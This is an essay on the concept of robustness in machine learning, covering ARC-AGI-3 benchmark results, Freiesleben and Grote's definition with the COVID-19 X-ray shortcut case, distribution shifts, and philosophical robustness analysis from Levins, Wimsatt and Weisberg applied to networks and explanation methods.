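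The test is more lenient than it sounds. Any program that solves both games also solves each one, so it cannot be shorter than the shortest program for either. If the separate programs are as short as possible, the inequality can hold only when all three programs have the same length. If two games have 1,000-line solutions that share 800 lines, a joint program would need about 1,200 lines, and the games would pass as distinct. In practice, near-copies fail the test, as do pairs for which someone finds a general method that the separate programs did not use.

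It also compares games with one another, while robustness depends on how a task compares with what the network has already learned. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) also considers who has seen the task before. He defines system-centric generalisation as success in situations that are new to the system, and developer-aware generalisation as success in situations that are new to its developers as well. A network may play a game for the first time after its developers have spent months preparing it for games of that kind.

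Chollet, who devised the ARC benchmarks, uses "robustness" to mean nearly the opposite of what Tamir and Shech mean. He applies the word to success on new cases from a known distribution, such as a classifier correctly labeling new pictures of cats and dogs, which Tamir and Shech would call reliability. He uses "flexibility" for the ability to handle a broad range of tasks, including ones nobody foresaw.

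### Networks trained on almost everything

Reliability becomes harder to tell from robustness as the training data grow. Suppose that one network was trained only on photographs of house cats and another on both photographs and cartoons of them, and that both recognise cartoon cats equally well. In Tamir and Shech's sense, this counts as robustness for the first network but as reliability for the second, because the second network's training data included cartoons. Today's largest networks learn from material on almost every subject, so it is often unclear whether a task falls outside their training data.

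Reliability becomes less informative too. If a source mixes many kinds of task, and kind $k$ makes up a share $w_k$ of the cases, the overall error is

$$R = \sum_k w_k R_k,$$

where $R_k$ is the error on that kind. Take 1,000 kinds of task with equal shares. A network that errs on 5% of cases in 990 of them, and on every case in the other ten, has an overall error of 5.95%. Its total failure on ten kinds of task adds less than one percentage point. Anyone who relies on the network for one of those ten needs the error for that kind separately.

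The ARC-AGI-3 benchmark provides some evidence that the distinction is still useful, because its results show that very broad training had clearly not made every task familiar to models. When it came out in March 2026, four leading general-purpose models scored between 0.10% and 0.50% on a hidden set of 55 games, although people could solve every game without training. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reports that two newer models, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, also stayed below 1%.

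The scores then rose fast. In November 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100%, and ARC Prize's *Results* lists 99.09% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 97.72% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, notes that GPT-6.2 Astra reached 100% only on a set-up adapted to its provider.

The scoring rule makes these results a good match for Tamir and Shech's idea of robustness. For each level, the benchmark divides the human baseline's number of actions by the player's and squares the result, so a player that takes twice as many actions as the baseline gets a quarter of the credit. The benchmark therefore measures how much experience a system needs with a new game, much as Tamir and Shech ask how much further training a new task requires. Here, though, the system learns while it plays, with its weights fixed. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*,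 the earlier GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96.0% of levels with the adapted set-up.

ARC Prize also tests models on a standard set-up, and the gap between scores on the two set-ups raises a problem for an account that locates robustness in a network's learned representation. On the standard set-up, the model carries forward only the notes it writes down. The adapted set-up also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next, and compresses long histories so that the model can reuse its earlier work. This change raised GPT-6 Astra's best score from 62.7% to 99.9%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a similar jump for GPT-5.6 Sol. In one game, no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level, but GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels once it could keep its reasoning.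 The trained model was the same in these comparisons, so what it had learned in training cannot explain the difference in score. The ability to handle a new game belongs to the network together with its memory arrangements, and a claim of robustness should name both.

A score of 100% may not show robustness in Tamir and Shech's sense. The hidden games were designed to differ from the public ones, and the models received no further training on them, but the format had been public for months, so developers could have prepared models for it. They can have a model invent similar puzzles, solve them and check the answers, then train it on the successful reasoning, repeating this millions of times. The ARC Prize Foundation believes that something like this happened, by accident or on purpose, with its two earlier benchmarks. As evidence, it cites a test in which Gemini 3 Deep Think used the benchmark's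 numbers for colours (3 for green, 6 for magenta), although the prompt mentioned neither the numbering nor the benchmark.

Keeping the test games hidden does not rule out training on similar ones. The foundation also runs a contest for systems entered specifically to play ARC-AGI-3, and Faisal reports a winning score of 72.56%. If OpenAI trained GPT-6.2 Astra on a great many similar games, its score of 100% is closer to reliability. If it did not, the score is strong evidence of robustness. Outsiders cannot check whether it did. The distinction between reliability and robustness therefore still applies to very broadly trained networks, but it depends on how the network, its training data and the task are related, which a score alone does not show.

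*A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* has as its main proposal the Fractured Understanding Hypothesis, which holds that networks often understand, but in fragments. Each fragment works well in its own area, but few general principles connect them. If this is right, a broadly trained network could be reliable on thousands of tasks and still fail on one that falls between the fragments. That would explain why a network can beat experts at one task and fail at another that people find easy. The paper takes its examples from smaller, well-defined problems and leaves large language models for separate treatment.

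GPT-6 Astra's notes suggest something more unified, at least within a single game. ARC Prize found that the model invented a compact shorthand for each game, recording where objects were, how they interacted and which moves should come next. This shorthand is closer to the one driver's map than to the other driver's lists, and it is the kind of structure that Tamir and Shech's third factor requires. But heavy practice on similar games could also have taught the model to take good notes. A type of game first published after the model's training ended would be a better test of its robustness, in Tamir and Shech's sense, than another perfect score on this type.

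## Robustness as stability under specified changes

Tamir and Shech leave people to judge which differences make a task new. Freiesleben and Grote (2023), in *Beyond generalization*, avoid that question by defining robustness so that anyone who calls something robust has to state what stays stable, under which changes, and within what margin. They give no matching definition of reliability.

Freiesleben and Grote saw a need for a definition because researchers were using "robustness" for many separate things. The word does not appear in the indexes of three influential textbooks on machine learning, and surveys of robustness tend to cover only one kind, such as resistance to adversarial examples. Freiesleben and Grote consider several explanations for this. They accept that people want robustness for different purposes. Makers of self-driving cars have to guard against attackers, while an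 epidemiologist forecasting the spread of a virus can ignore attackers but has to allow for people changing their behaviour because of the forecast. They reject the idea that "robustness" is an umbrella term for phenomena with no common structure, and offer a definition that fits them all. They also reject the idea that another concept, such as generalisation, could replace it.

### A claim with four blanks

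Freiesleben and Grote regard a claim that something is robust as incomplete until someone specifies four things, although in everyday speech people call a coffee machine robust without specifying any of them.

The target is whatever should stay stable, such as a network's accuracy. The modifier is whatever changes, such as the make of X-ray machine. The modifier has to come before the target in the sequence of choosing a task, collecting data, training and deployment, because otherwise changing it could not affect the target.

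The domain is the range of changes to the modifier under consideration. If a target stayed the same under every possible change, it would not depend on the modifier, and its robustness would be trivial. A domain of all possible conditions of use also makes little sense, because every network does badly in some of them. The tolerance is how much the target may change. A filter for emails from fraudulent academic publishers can have a loose tolerance, but a program that supports doctors' decisions needs a tight one.

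Freiesleben and Grote put these together as an inequality. A target $T$ is robust to a modifier $M$ if

$$d\left(T,\; T_{do(M)=m}\right) \le \alpha \quad \text{for every } m \in \mathcal{D},$$

where $\mathcal{D}$ is the domain, $\alpha$ is the tolerance and $d$ measures the distance between two values of the target. The notation $do(M)=m$ comes from the statistics of causation. It means that someone sets the modifier to $m$, as opposed to finding it there. Nobody has to carry out the change, as long as the target would stay stable if somebody did. Bjerring (2025), in *Algorithmic Robustness*, similarly describes robustness as keeping up performance across both real and hypothetical conditions.

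Suppose a network is right for 92% of X-rays from machine A, 90% from B, 88% from C and 80% from D. With a tolerance of five percentage points, its accuracy is robust to a change from A to B or C, but not if the domain also includes D. With a tolerance of 15 points, it is robust over all four. The inequality uses a distance, which ignores direction, so when the target is accuracy it should be corrected to count only falls. Otherwise, a machine on which accuracy rose to 98% would also break the five-point tolerance.

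Network scientists use much the same scheme. *Structural Robustness and Vulnerability of Networks* (2024) defines robustness as the insensitivity of a property of a modelled system to a set of disturbances, and calls "Are bacteria robust?" an underspecified question. It adds that specifying these details can resolve many supposed contradictions between studies. For example, people who disagree about whether Google's mammogram reader was robust in London may have different targets in mind, with some judging its AUC and others the share of women it flagged.

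The choice of tolerance can matter just as much. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026) tests reasoning models, which are language models that write out steps before answering. The researchers interfered with a model's written steps in one of seven ways and then had it continue eight times from that point. The target is a correct final answer, the modifier is the written reasoning, and the domain is the seven interventions. The paper defines three tolerances, which require at least one, at least five or all eight continuations to end in the right answer. If each continuation independently had an 80% chance of being right, a model would meet the first tolerance almost always, the second 94% of the time and the third only 17% of the time. The paper focuses on the second, under which all nine models were robust to all seven interventions, and the larger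 models were more robust than the smaller ones.

### Three targets in one COVID-19 case

Freiesleben and Grote's running example, a network that diagnoses COVID-19 from chest X-rays, comes from DeGrave, Janizek and Lee's *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020). Early in the pandemic, several groups reported accurate networks for this task. Many had taken their positive X-rays from one source and their negative ones from another. DeGrave and colleagues rebuilt such a dataset, with 408 positive images, mostly from figures in scientific publications, and 112,120 negative ones from the NIH. Any systematic difference between the two sources therefore predicted the diagnosis perfectly.

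The most important target is performance in use, with the source of the images as the modifier. On X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain, the networks lost half of their predictive performance, more than any sensible tolerance would allow. DeGrave and colleagues tested other explanations for the drop. Simpler networks showed the same drop, and it persisted when a Spanish X-ray counted as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19 on it. Networks trained on the Spanish images, where positive and negative cases came from the same region, again did well on their own test data and badly elsewhere.

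Even if the networks had stayed accurate in Spain, that would not have shown that they had learned to recognise the disease. The positioning of patients differed between positive and negative cases in both datasets, so it was a shortcut that worked in both. A network that relied on it could keep its accuracy across the whole domain, and its performance would then satisfy the inequality and be robust in Freiesleben and Grote's sense.

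A single prediction can also be the target, with the content of the image as the modifier. DeGrave and colleagues found that changes with no medical meaning affected predictions of COVID-19 from X-rays. X-rays usually carry a laterality marker, a letter that identifies the patient's left or right side, and its style differed between the sources. When the researchers swapped the markers of positive and negative images, a marker typical of the positive images raised the predicted odds of COVID-19, and one typical of the negative images lowered them. Swapping random patches of the same size had a significantly smaller effect. Moving the collarbone region to the top of the image also raised the predicted odds.

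Some changes to an input should change the prediction. For example, if someone edits the cloudy areas out of an image of a patient's lungs, the diagnosis should change. The domain should therefore contain only changes that should not affect the diagnosis, and choosing them takes medical knowledge. Freiesleben and Grote treat some questions of fairness in the same way, with a person's gender or ethnicity as the modifier.

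Explanations of a network's output are another target of robustness. DeGrave and colleagues used saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that contributed most to the result. Schuster and Boge (2025), in *How can we trust opaque systems?*, cite an experiment in which adding a constant to the input altered several kinds of saliency map although the network's prediction stayed the same. They cite another in which the maps for trained networks looked strikingly like those for untrained networks with random weights. Those maps were too stable, since a map that hardly depends on the network cannot explain what the network does. Freiesleben and Grote also mention this result and count this kind of robustness against the maps. Schuster and Boge's condition for explanation methods resembles Freiesleben and Grote's definition, but it also requires different explanations for different cases.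 DeGrave and colleagues' conclusions are safer than the maps alone would make them, because the researchers also swapped the markers to test directly what the maps had suggested.

People who want to change a decision are often given a counterfactual explanation, such as "with £10,000 more income you would have got the loan". Jiang, Leofante and colleagues, in *Robust Counterfactual Explanations in Machine Learning*, report severe robustness problems with the leading methods for producing these explanations. An explanation can fail if the bank retrains its network before the applicant has earned the extra money, and £10,000 is no longer enough. *Probabilistic Framework for Robustness of Counterfactual Explanations Under Data Shifts* addresses this case by considering all data distributions within a stated distance of the current one. The distance depends on how much probability one would have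 to move, and how far, to turn one distribution into the other. This gives Freiesleben and Grote's domain a numerical size, though someone still has to choose that size.

### Testing robustness and improving it

Researchers test robustness by varying the conditions while keeping the network fixed, and they try to improve it by changing how they collect the data or train the network while keeping the conditions fixed. Freiesleben and Grote separate testing from improving because success at one does not guarantee success at the other. Suppose that altering the backgrounds of the training images raises a network's accuracy on images from machine D from 60% to 75%. If its accuracy on images from machine A is 92%, the network has improved but still fails a test that allows a difference of at most five points.

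Developers can also check a dataset for shortcuts before they train a model on it. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* introduces "shortcut detectives", networks that each respond to one kind of irrelevant feature, such as the sharpness of the image. If a detective can separate the positive cases in a dataset from the negative ones, the dataset contains that shortcut. The detectives found sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx, an early open dataset from computer scientists, but found neither in three datasets that medical professionals had curated. Those three datasets may still contain shortcuts for which nobody has built a detective.

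Collecting more images is a less certain remedy. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs*, which describes a tool that flags suspect X-rays for human review, warns that more data does not necessarily help against shortcuts. More images from the same two sources would still differ in the same way.

### Shifts from nature, from attackers and from the network itself

Most of the changes Freiesleben and Grote discuss are distribution shifts, which they sort by cause. Natural shifts come from new cameras, different lighting, other patients or the passing of time. For instance, a dry cough and a loss of smell were clear signs of COVID-19 in 2020 but were less common with the variants of late 2022. A network that diagnosed people from their symptoms in 2020 would have been out of date by late 2022, even if it had been perfect at the start.

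Adversarial shifts are changes made by someone who wants the network to fail. Added noise made GoogLeNet classify an image of a panda as a gibbon, and similar noise can make a network classify a harmless mole as a malignant tumour with high confidence. An attacker often does not need access to the network's internals, because an alteration that fools one network tends to fool others. Most known defences work only against certain attacks, and some may lower accuracy on ordinary cases.

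A network's own predictions can also cause a shift, which researchers call performative prediction. If a hospital used the COVID-19 network to decide whom to treat first, patients who distrust algorithms might go elsewhere, and the network would then diagnose a different group from the one it was trained for. When people deliberately change their behaviour to get a better result, researchers call the problem strategic classification.

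In an invented example, a bank has 100 applicants with credit scores from 0 to 99, one at each score, and those who score 50 or more will repay. The bank's network has learned this and approves everyone who scores 50 or more. Applicants then learn that making many small transactions can raise a score by up to ten points without improving their ability to repay. Those who can reach the threshold this way add just enough points to do so.

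| Bank's threshold | Who gets a loan, by original score | Loans to people who will not repay |
|---|---|---|
| 50, before anyone adds points | 50 and above | 0 |
| 50, afterwards | 40 and above | 10 |
| 55 | 45 and above | 5 |
| 60 | 50 and above | 0 |

The bank retrains its network on the new scores. Most people exactly at the threshold do not repay, so the threshold rises to 51, and the applicants adjust again. This continues until the threshold reaches 55. Of the eleven people who now score exactly 55, six will repay and five will not. If the bank considers refusing someone who would repay as bad as lending to someone who won't, it has no reason to refuse all eleven, so the threshold stays at 55. The bank would have made no mistakes with a threshold of 60, but retraining does not raise it that far.

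Freiesleben and Grote note that retraining is the usual remedy and that it starts the cycle again. Stable states with good performance exist only under demanding conditions. The bank's case also shows why this kind of shift is hard to fit into their definition. If the X-ray machine changes, a developer can write down the domain first and then compare several networks on it. When the network causes the shift, each network brings about different conditions, so the developer has to predict separately how applicants will respond to each one. Hornischer (2026), in *Robustness and trustworthiness in AI*, fits such cases into a formal version of the account by treating the conditions after a period of use as "similar" to the conditions before it.

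### Whether another concept would do

Freiesleben and Grote argue that robustness is more than generalisation in the ordinary statistical sense, which concerns only new data from the same source as the training data. The COVID-19 networks support their view.

Robustness is harder to separate from out-of-distribution generalisation. Freiesleben and Grote give three reasons for distinguishing the two. They argue that people who speak of out-of-distribution generalisation do not say which distributions they mean or how large a drop in performance is acceptable, that they consider only performance, and that they leave out causes. The lack of detail is easy to fix. The sentence "This network generalises to X-rays from Valencia with a drop of at most five points" specifies everything that the inequality requires. For performance under distribution shift, then, robustness in their sense is very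 close to out-of-distribution generalisation with the distributions and the acceptable drop specified. Their second reason is stronger, because robustness can also concern targets other than performance, such as a saliency map, whose stability is not a kind of generalisation.

Extrapolation means making predictions for inputs outside the region that the training data cover. It assumes that the relation between inputs and right answers stays the same, whereas a claim of robustness can cover changes in that relation, such as the changing symptoms of COVID-19. Freiesleben and Grote conclude that extrapolation is at most one kind of robustness. The distinction holds, but a fixed network can cope with a changed relation only to a limited extent. Suppose the mix of symptoms is the same in 2020 and 2022, but 20% of patients have symptoms for which the right answer differs between the two years.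 A network that receives only the symptoms as input, and always gives the same answer for the same symptoms, will be wrong about each of those patients in at least one of the years, so its error rates for the two years add up to at least 20%.

Uncertainty quantification, the practice of estimating how far a result might be off, weights each scenario by how likely it is. A claim of robustness must hold in every scenario in the domain, regardless of likelihood. If a network loses two points of accuracy at 99 hospitals and 40 points at one, its average loss is only 2.38 points, but it is not robust with a tolerance of five points. Robustness is therefore the better guide for someone who has to guarantee a minimum everywhere in the domain. The verdict also depends heavily on which scenarios the domain includes, because leaving out that one hospital would reverse it.

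The two ideas are closer than this contrast suggests. Suppose a hospital is picked at random from a finite list, and every hospital on the list has some chance of being picked. A network is robust across the list exactly when the chance of exceeding the tolerance at the picked hospital is zero. Assessing robustness therefore doesn't require finding the probabilities of picking each hospital, and Freiesleben and Grote point out that there is often no sensible way to find such probabilities for new conditions of use.

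### Stable but useless

Freiesleben and Grote call generalisation under training conditions a necessary condition for robustness, but their inequality does not require it. The predictions of a model that always answers "yes" never change, so they are robust by that inequality with a tolerance of zero, even if the model generalises poorly.

Testing for stable accuracy instead of stable predictions catches only some of the models that ignore their input. Suppose a test compares balanced cases with cases from a clinic where 1% are "yes". The accuracy of a model that always answers "yes" falls from 50% to 1%, so it fails the test. But the accuracy of a model that always answers "no" rises from 50% to 99%, so it passes if the test counts only falls. If the target is the AUC, both models score 0.5 everywhere and pass. Both can also pass if the target is whether accuracy is at least 85%, because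 they stay below that standard as long as the cases are balanced.

No choice of target can solve this in general, because the inequality compares the target only with its own starting value, so anything that starts badly and stays bad will pass. The definition could instead require a fixed value, such as at least 85% accuracy under every condition in the domain, including the training conditions. Robustness would then require generalisation. But it would also amount to doing well on a list of named distributions, which is already what a carefully specified claim of out-of-distribution generalisation means.

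A better solution for Freiesleben and Grote is to keep the bare definition and treat generalisation as a condition for its being worth applying. They say that the concept applies to any model, but that analysing a model's robustness is meaningful only once the model generalises well enough. On this reading, the model that always answers "yes" is robust, but its robustness doesn't matter. Calling generalisation "necessary" is then misleading, and anyone who reports that a network is robust in this sense should also report its accuracy.

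Hornischer proves that one natural definition of robustness allows only trivial behaviour. Under this definition, whenever a network shows some behaviour on an input, such as reading it as a "2", it must show the same behaviour on every input within a fixed distance. If one can also turn any realistic input into any other gradually, through realistic inputs only, the network must show the behaviour always or never. Similarly, a yes-or-no classifier can satisfy a Lipschitz bound only if it is constant.

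If each input can have its own distance, however small, almost everything counts as robust. For example, a network might answer "stop sign" whenever a continuous score is above 0.9. If a picture scores 0.901, all sufficiently similar pictures also score above 0.9, so the network's "stop sign" answers count as robust however it was trained. Hornischer considers a probabilistic version more promising, in which a behaviour is robust if it is likely enough, say more than 70% likely, on inputs drawn at random with similar ones favoured. Freiesleben and Grote's definition is compatible with all three versions, so Hornischer's theorem limits how people can use the definition but does not refute it.

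### Whether the relation has to be causal

Freiesleben and Grote describe robustness as a causal concept, in which the modifier is a cause of the target. Schuster and Boge object in a footnote that scientists also check the robustness of purely theoretical results, by changing an assumption and seeing whether the result still follows. The link between assumption and result may then be deductive, and Schuster and Boge find it strange to say that changing the assumption causes the result to change.

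Their example comes from scientific modelling in general, while Freiesleben and Grote meant their definition for machine learning. A similar worry applies there, because a network's output is a mathematical function of its input. Freiesleben and Grote anticipated this worry and gave two replies. First, experiments on networks are not purely formal, because the networks run on physical machines. Second, one can still describe a purely functional relation causally, even if the description is more elaborate than the case requires. Where there are causal links beyond the function, they think only a causal analysis makes sense. *Machine Learning models as Mathematics* notes a wider tendency to apply philosophical accounts of explanation to machine learning, although philosophers developed them mainly for concrete phenomena.

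Schuster and Boge's objection seems right for single predictions. Whether a network would give two inputs different outputs is a matter of calculation, and the answer doesn't depend on whether a computer exists to run the network, although a physical computer can introduce hardware faults.

The causal reading matters when assessing performance in use. Suppose one hospital has a newer X-ray machine and older patients than another. Comparing the network's accuracy at the two hospitals would not isolate the effect of the machine. The notation $do(M)=m$ means changing the machine while keeping the patients the same. DeGrave and colleagues' comparison between datasets changed the patients, the hospitals and the image processing together. Their marker swap changed one feature and used random patches as a control, so only the swap could establish that the markers themselves affected the output.

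A developer who wants to repair a network needs this kind of causal information, but a hospital deciding whether to buy the network mainly needs to know how accurate it will be there, whatever the cause. Both can use the inequality if $T_{do(M)=m}$ means the value of the target when the modifier is $m$, and is read causally only when the question is what produced the change.

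## Robustness as agreement between independent methods

In an older sense from the philosophy of science, a result is robust if several independent models or methods lead to it. Robustness analysis is the practice of trying different ways to reach the same result, whereas applying Freiesleben and Grote's definition means testing one network under different conditions.

In *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology* (1966), the biologist Levins recommended this practice because his field could not do without false models. A faithful model of several species evolving in a changing environment might need 100 simultaneous equations and hundreds of measurements, some of which would each take a lifetime. Biologists simplify instead, and then cannot tell whether a result comes from the biology or from the simplifications. Levins proposed studying the same problem with several models that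 share a biological assumption but simplify in different ways. He called a result shared by all the models a "robust theorem", and concluded that "our truth is the intersection of independent lies". According to *Socio-ecological webs and sites of sociality*, Levins was not offering a guarantee of truth.

One of Levins's robust theorems is that species in an uncertain environment evolve to live in a wide range of conditions. He derived it from a model with two kinds of environment, another with a continuous range of environments, and a third that tracks a single gene. He also gave an example of a fragile result, that fast-breeding species have smaller average populations. Two models supported it, but he traced both derivations to the same doubtful assumption, that a high breeding rate also makes an overcrowded population crash faster.

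The philosopher William Wimsatt extended the idea to all of science in a 1981 paper, which Soler, Trizio and colleagues (2012) reprinted in *Characterizing the Robustness of Science*. The methods can be different senses, instruments, experiments or mathematical derivations. Wimsatt's procedure is to compare several independent methods, look for what stays the same across them, find out how far the agreement extends and what it depends on, and explain any disagreements.

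Wimsatt used simple probability to argue that this makes conclusions safer. If an argument has $m$ steps, and each has an independent probability $p$ of being wrong, then

$$P(\text{some step is wrong}) = 1-(1-p)^m.$$

With ten steps and a 5% chance of error at each, the argument has a 40% chance of containing a mistake. But if there are $k$ independent arguments for the same conclusion, and each has a probability $q$ of failing, then

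$$P(\text{every argument fails}) = q^k.$$

Three arguments that each have a 40% chance of failing have only a 6.4% chance of all failing.

### Weisberg's four steps

Weisberg (2005), in *Robustness Analysis*, explains the practice with models of predators and prey. In the simplest one, $V$ is the number of prey and $P$ the number of predators:

$$\frac{dV}{dt} = rV - aVP, \qquad \frac{dP}{dt} = abVP - mP.$$

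Here $r$ is the growth rate of the prey, $m$ is the death rate of the predators, $a$ is the rate at which predators catch prey, and $b$ is the rate at which they turn caught prey into young. Both populations rise and fall for ever, around averages of

$$\hat{P} = \frac{r}{a}, \qquad \hat{V} = \frac{m}{ab}.$$

A pesticide that kills both species lowers $r$ and raises $m$, so on average there are fewer predators and more prey. For example, with $a = 0.1$, $b = 0.5$, $r = 1$ and $m = 0.5$, both averages are 10. If the pesticide changes $r$ to 0.8 and $m$ to 0.6, the averages become 8 predators and 12 prey. This result, called the Volterra principle, means that spraying can leave a farmer with more pests.

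Weisberg's analysis has four steps:

1. Examine a varied group of models for a common result. The Volterra principle survives if one adds a limit on the number of prey, and also if predators can eat only so much. The endless regular oscillations disappear as soon as the number of prey has a limit.
2. Find the structure that the models share and that produces the result. Here, the abundance of predators depends mostly on the growth rate of the prey, and the abundance of prey mostly on the death rate of the predators.
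3. Interpret the mathematics as a claim about the world, in this case about real animals.
4. Vary the situation further to discover what would break the link between the structure and the result.

The product is a conditional statement: other things being equal, if the common structure is present, the result will follow.

Freiesleben and Grote illustrate the method with an example from Lloyd's *Confirmation and Robustness of Climate Models* (2010). Many climate models include greenhouse gases as a cause of warming. In Weisberg's terms, warming is the common result and the effect of greenhouse gases is the common structure. The robust theorem is that, other things being equal, the planet will warm if the concentration of these gases rises. The presence of this structure in so many models supports the claim that greenhouse gases contribute to real warming.

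The biologist Steven Orzack and the philosopher Elliott Sober objected that agreement between models is not evidence about the world. If all the models are false, as idealised models are, a consequence they share may still be false. Weisberg replies that robustness analysis only identifies the conditional statement. Support for that statement comes from earlier evidence that this kind of mathematics can represent such systems. Predicting what will happen in a particular field also requires showing that the common structure is present there and that nothing interferes with it. This answers the objection, but agreement then provides less support than Levins's slogan suggests. Climate scientists have further evidence from observations that support their models, as Lloyd discusses.

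### Agreement for a shared bad reason

Several methods can agree because they share a mistake. Wimsatt describes twelve mathematical models of group selection (natural selection between whole groups of organisms), nearly all of which implied that group selection should rarely matter. The biologist Michael Wade then tested group selection on flour beetles and found that it could overpower opposing selection between individuals.

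Wade re-examined the models and found five unrealistic assumptions that many of them shared. One was that groups differ in how long they last but not in how fast they produce new groups. Each assumption made group selection look weaker. Every model contained at least three of them, and five models contained all five. The modellers included both supporters and sceptics of group selection, so Wimsatt blames a shared habit of treating groups as mere collections of individuals.

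The possibility of a shared flaw limits how much agreement among additional methods can reduce the risk of error. Suppose each method has a 10% chance of failing independently, and there is a 5% chance of a flaw that makes them all fail together. The possibility of this flaw raises the chance that three methods all fail from 0.1% to about 5.1%, and adding a hundred more methods could not bring it below 5%.

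This problem arises for climate models, many of which share components and computer code. Dethier reports an apparent consensus among philosophers that agreement between climate models does not significantly confirm hypotheses about the future, because the models are not independent enough.

Harris's *Robustness Reexamined* (2025) uses two imaginary murder investigations to show why independence matters. In one, exactly one person in a room saw the murder, the others can only guess, and the investigator has no reason to suspect collusion. Suppose there are three people and five equally likely suspects, and the witness tells the truth. If the first person names suspect 1, the probability that suspect 1 is guilty rises from 20% to 47%. It rises to 73% if the second person gives the same name, and to 100% if the third does too. Although only one of them saw the murder, their agreement is good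 evidence because they answer independently.

In Harris's other investigation, either everyone in the room saw the murder or nobody did, and they have all committed to the same answer. The first answer may be informative, but the others add nothing, so an investigator needs to know whether the people could have given different answers.

Researchers can sometimes check whether methods make the same mistakes by looking at cases where the methods ought not to agree. Methods that don't agree in such cases have what psychologists call discriminant validity. In *Two Senses of Experimental Robustness*, Karaca describes how this property was used in the discovery of the top quark at Fermilab, the American particle physics laboratory. A top quark nearly always produces a b quark, and the researchers had three algorithms for detecting b quarks. The algorithms agreed on collisions that contained b quarks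 and tended not to agree on those that did not. If they had made the same mistakes, their agreement would have been much weaker evidence of b quarks.

Karaca contrasts this with an experiment from the 1960s on how often a particle called the kaon decays in a certain way. Two methods of analysis gave 2.0 and 2.2 decays in every 100,000, and theory predicted 1.6. But the researchers did not investigate how correlated the two methods were, so in Karaca's view they claimed robustness without proving it.

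Karaca calls agreement between methods *result robustness*, and distinguishes it from *procedure robustness*, a procedure's capacity to keep performing its function when its inputs vary. Procedure robustness fits Freiesleben and Grote's definition, with the procedure's function as the target and its inputs as the modifier. Karaca's example is the ATLAS experiment at CERN's Large Hadron Collider, which can store only a tiny fraction of the collisions it produces. To keep those that might reveal the Higgs boson or unknown particles, its selection procedure uses varied criteria, such as one isolated electron above a certain energy, or two isolated photons.

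According to Karaca, this procedure is robust because it is sensitive to many kinds of interesting collision. A procedure that always kept the most common collisions would be consistent but would miss the ones the experiment was built to find. Insensitive procedures can also produce false agreement, because several of them may fail to detect something that is there. Karaca therefore treats procedure robustness as necessary but not sufficient for result robustness.

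### What carries over to networks

Freiesleben and Grote think Weisberg's kind of robustness analysis transfers badly to machine learning. Developers mostly want accurate predictions, and care whether a network captures the structure of the world only if that improves its predictions. Networks are also opaque. A biologist can see what structure two predator models share by comparing a few lines of algebra, but nobody can do this by reading a network's millions of weights. Finally, developers usually test one network on many datasets rather than compare many networks. When they have several good networks, they tend to combine them into a more accurate system, called an ensemble, instead of studying what the networks have in common.

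Comparing the weights would not reveal a common structure, because very different weights can produce similar performance, which researchers call the Rashomon effect. In 2020 D'Amour and colleagues described a related problem, which they called "underspecification": one training procedure can produce many networks that score equally well on test data but behave very differently in use. Some of their networks for eye screening differed only in the random numbers used in training, yet their performance varied much more on images from an unfamiliar type of camera than on ordinary test images. *The Boundaries of Verifiable Accuracy, Robustness, and Generalisation in Deep Learning* later gave a related proof that equally accurate networks can differ in stability.

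Underspecification gives developers a reason to compare networks. The invented side-cue and core-cue models, for example, were right in 95% and 90% of test cases. If their cues err independently, the two models give the same answer in 86% of test cases but in only 18% of cases in use. A clinic could notice this drop without knowing any of the correct answers. It would then know that something had changed, though not which model to trust.

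Agreement is much weaker evidence than disagreement here. Ten networks that all followed the side cue would agree on every case and be wrong in 90% of cases in use. Like the people in Harris's second investigation, they would give the same answer whether or not it was true. Networks trained on the same data are especially likely to share a shortcut, so agreement is stronger evidence when developers train the networks on data from different sources. But data from different sources can still contain the same shortcut, as two datasets did with the positioning of patients in DeGrave and colleagues' study of COVID-19.

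### Agreement between explanations

The older sense of robustness applies more directly to explanations of what a network does, because researchers have many methods for producing them. Besides saliency maps, these include LIME, which fits a simple model to the network's behaviour around a single case, and SHAP, which divides the credit for an output among the input features. Researchers usually have no known correct explanation to check the results against. Schuster and Boge therefore propose that different methods should agree with one another and that each should give consistent explanations itself.

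Let $z$ be a case, meaning an input together with the network's output, and let $E(z)$ and $\hat{E}(z)$ be the explanations that two methods give for it. A translation $\varphi$ puts the second explanation into the same form as the first, for instance by turning SHAP's numbers into a heat map. The distance between explanations is $d$, and the distance between cases is $d'$. People choose the limits $\varepsilon$, $\gamma$, $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\delta$ to suit the context.

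| Requirement | In symbols | Violation that Schuster and Boge cite |
|---|---|---|
| Two methods explain the same case alike | $d(E(z), \varphi(\hat{E}(z))) < \varepsilon$ | In some studies, SHAP and LIME rarely agreed |
| Two methods explain distinct cases differently | $d'(z, z') > \gamma \Rightarrow d(E(z), \varphi(\hat{E}(z'))) > \varepsilon'$ | None |
| One method explains similar cases alike | $d'(z, z') < \alpha \Rightarrow d(E(z), E(z')) < \delta$ | Adding a constant to the input changed several kinds of saliency map, though not the prediction |
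| One method explains distinct cases differently | $d'(z, z') > \beta \Rightarrow d(E(z), E(z')) > \delta'$ | Two radically different predictions had very similar saliency maps |

Schuster and Boge call the first two requirements "explanatory robustness" and the last two "explanation method robustness". They would first test each method on its own and then compare only the methods that pass, because inconsistent methods might agree by chance.

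All four requirements also apply to whole networks, using the distance between two networks instead of the distance between two cases. Saliency maps for trained and untrained networks are similar, which violates the requirement that different networks have different explanations.

The demand for distinct explanations is too strict as it stands. Two photographs of different cats may be far apart in every pixel, and yet "it has a cat's ears" may be the right explanation for both. Schuster and Boge allow a weaker version,

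$$P\left[\,d(E(z), E(z')) < \Delta \;\middle|\; d'(z, z') > \beta\,\right] < \lambda.$$

Two distinct cases should rarely get nearly the same explanation. With $\lambda = 0.05$, this must happen for fewer than 5% of pairs.

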